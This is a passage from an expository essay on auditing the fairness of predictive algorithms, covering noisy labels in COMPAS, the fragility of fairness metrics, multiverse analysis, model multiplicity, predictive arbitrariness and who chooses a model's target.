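Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied it to COMPAS. They assumed that the police arrest no innocent people and, for simplicity, that only White defendants had offences missing from their records. Among White defendants, COMPAS had a false-alarm rate of 23 per cent and missed 48 per cent of those rearrested. To see what hidden offences could do to these rates, take 1,000 White defendants, of whom 400 were rearrested. The tool then raised about 140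 false alarms among the other 600 and missed 192 of the 400. If H of the 600 did reoffend without being caught:

(140 − H) / (600 − H) ≤ true false-alarm rate ≤ 140 / (600 − H)

Fogliato and colleagues consider what happens if 12 per cent of White defendants are hidden reoffenders, which would make the two races' reoffending rates equal. With H = 120, the result depends on how the tool had labelled those 120 people:

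| Labels of the hidden reoffenders | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All high risk | 4% | 37% |
| High risk as often as recorded reoffenders | 16% | 48% |
| All low risk | 29% | 60% |

Under COMPAS, Black defendants had a higher false-alarm rate and a lower miss rate than White defendants. Both gaps would shrink only if the White false-alarm rate rose above 23 per cent and the White miss rate fell below 48 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues proved that no placement of the hidden reoffenders can do both, and most placements widen the gaps. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates are a by-product of unequal rearrest rates.

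In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) built software that does such calculations for several problems at once. They examined 14 data sets that researchers often use to test fairness methods, and found at least one of three problems in each: proxy labels, missing people, or outcomes that the organization had influenced. For instance, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes people in that group more likely to default, and then records more defaults among them.

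One analysis of the Adult data allowed up to 5 per cent of labels to be wrong and 5 per cent of people to be missing. In the worst case, the gap in error rates between groups could then reach the measure's maximum. A small amount of error can have this effect because the errors may all fall in one small part of the data. If the high earners in one group make up 4 per cent of the data, wrong labels on 5 per cent of the data are enough to mislabel all of them. The worst case may be very unlikely, but ruling it out requires knowing how the errors arose.

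Assumptions narrow the range of possible results, sometimes too much. In the COMPAS example, assuming that the tool treats hidden and recorded reoffenders alike reduces the range to a single miss rate of 48 per cent. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption creates a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible. They also found that the measure of equal acceptance rates withstood errors better than measures that depend on outcomes, because it ignores outcomes. For the same reason, it can't show whether the model accepted the right people.

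### Reporting every defensible version

A developer usually makes one series of choices to get from the raw records to the final score, and reports one result. In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, the developer runs every combination of reasonable choices and reports all the results.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) varied nine design choices in models that predict which Americans with low incomes have public health insurance. The choices included whether to leave out race, how to group ages and where to set the cut-off, and together they gave 61,440 combinations. The fairness score was the largest gap in error rates between any two racial groups, from 0 (no gap) to 1. The scores covered the whole range and had little relation to how well the models predicted.

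The most influential choice was how the researchers divided people between the training and test sets, which accounted for 37.5 per cent of the variation in fairness. Few developers would think of that as a value judgment. Tiny groups may partly explain this effect, since the smallest racial category made up about 0.01 per cent of the data. If only one person in a category has a certain outcome, the error rate for that outcome is either 0 or 100 per cent. A measure based on the largest gap between groups will reflect that extreme rate, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

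Simson and colleagues then scored each model in 28 ways without changing it. They compared racial groups separately or merged all non-White groups into one, kept or dropped small groups, and tested on everyone or on a subset such as US citizens. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9. A company could therefore make almost any of these models look fair by choosing how to test it, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". They recommend publishing all the results and warn against simply picking the combination with the best score.

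Running 1 per cent of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices, so the method need not require a prohibitive amount of computation. Its main weakness is that the results depend on which choices the analyst lists. Simson and colleagues included dropping small groups because researchers do it, though they strongly discourage it. An analyst who left it out as indefensible would report a different range. The study also covered only one prediction task, so its ranking of choices may not hold for others.

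### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Two models that each misjudge 15 of 100 applicants can disagree about as many as 30 of them if they misjudge different people. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity* that a developer can therefore train many models, keep those whose accuracy is practically the same, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups or the one whose decisions are easiest to explain.

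Having equally accurate models to choose from also makes each decision harder to justify. If another model that was just as accurate would have approved a loan, the applicant can fairly ask why the bank used the one that refused it. Black and colleagues answer that developers should decide what they want from a model besides accuracy, and record their reasons. The legal scholar Pauline Kim concludes instead that nobody is entitled to a particular model, so choosing the less discriminatory one wrongs no one. Kim later co-wrote *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that companies in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for such models.

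In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues are more sceptical about what a set of equally good models can deliver. A flawed label is one reason for doubt. If managers recorded qualified people as unqualified, every model that closely matches their records will tend to reject those people, so choosing among the models will not help them much. *Model Multiplicity* deals only with decisions made after the target is chosen.

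### Predictions that depend on chance

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often a prediction depends on which records happened to be in the training sample. They drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and calculated how likely two of the models were to agree about a person. If 80 models say "high risk" and 21 say "low risk", for example, the chance is:

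1 − (2 × 80 × 21) / (101 × 100) ≈ 0.67

About half of the people in the COMPAS data scored below 0.7 with one common type of model. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so a single model's prediction for them was little better than a coin toss. Average error rates did not reveal this, because they were fairly close for White and non-White defendants.

The gap between groups also varied widely from model to model. A researcher who trains only a few models can therefore find a large gap that would be smaller or reversed in another sample. When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, error rates were nearly equal between groups in almost every task, before they applied any method to make predictions fairer. For one type of model on the COMPAS data, the false-alarm rates were 14.7 per cent for non-White defendants and 12.6 per cent for White ones. This doesn't show that COMPAS itself is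 fair, because Cooper and colleagues trained their own models, whereas ProPublica tested the commercial scores.

One remedy is to have several models vote and to make no prediction when too few agree. On the Adult data, the error rate was nearly 40 per cent for the people set aside and 8 per cent for the rest, compared with 17 per cent for ordinary models. But with a minimum agreement of 0.75, this method would leave almost half of the COMPAS cases undecided. A second version, which averages more before it votes, leaves fewer cases undecided but makes more mistakes. Somebody has to decide the remaining cases, and judges may be no more consistent than the models.

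A hundred models trained on cost might agree perfectly about which patients need help and all be wrong. Retraining on fresh samples is still useful for label audits, because some patients would move into or out of the top 100 even if the label stayed the same. A developer can retrain on cost with a fresh sample and count how many of the top 100 change. If 10 do, some of the 35 changes seen when the label was switched may not be due to the label.

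### Who gets to choose the target?

These checks are of little use to patients or applicants who never see the results, so a developer can publish a short record of the intended target, the label, the rejected alternatives and the results under each. The developer should also state which people the results apply to. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm whose reputation keeps most women from applying. Its hiring may look fair when compared only with its applicants.

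The study of the hospital algorithm is evidence that an audit can change a developer's mind, since the manufacturer repeated the analysis and worked with the researchers on a new label. But outside experts had obtained the data and found a large disparity, which gives a company more reason to act than a form filled in by its own staff. Research on how people use predictions offers limited help. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that only a small fraction examined problems with the target.

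The Chicago Booth playbook says that the ideal target "embodies our value system", which leaves open who "we" are. Publishing a record lets other people object, but the developer still chooses. Involving them earlier can give them more power, depending on the terms:

| What the hospital does | What patients can do | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes its label and reasons | Object afterwards | The hospital |
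| Asks patients what the programme should achieve | Suggest outcomes that staff overlooked | The hospital |
| Lets a panel choose between labels | Decide among the options on the list | The panel, within limits set by whoever wrote the list |
| Needs the panel's consent to proceed | Stop the project | The hospital and the panel together |

A hospital can write down its preferred label before the panel first meets, then compare it with the final choice to see whether the panel made any difference. It should also choose the panel's members carefully. Patients already in the programme are the easiest to find, but if the old model selected patients by cost, that label favoured them.
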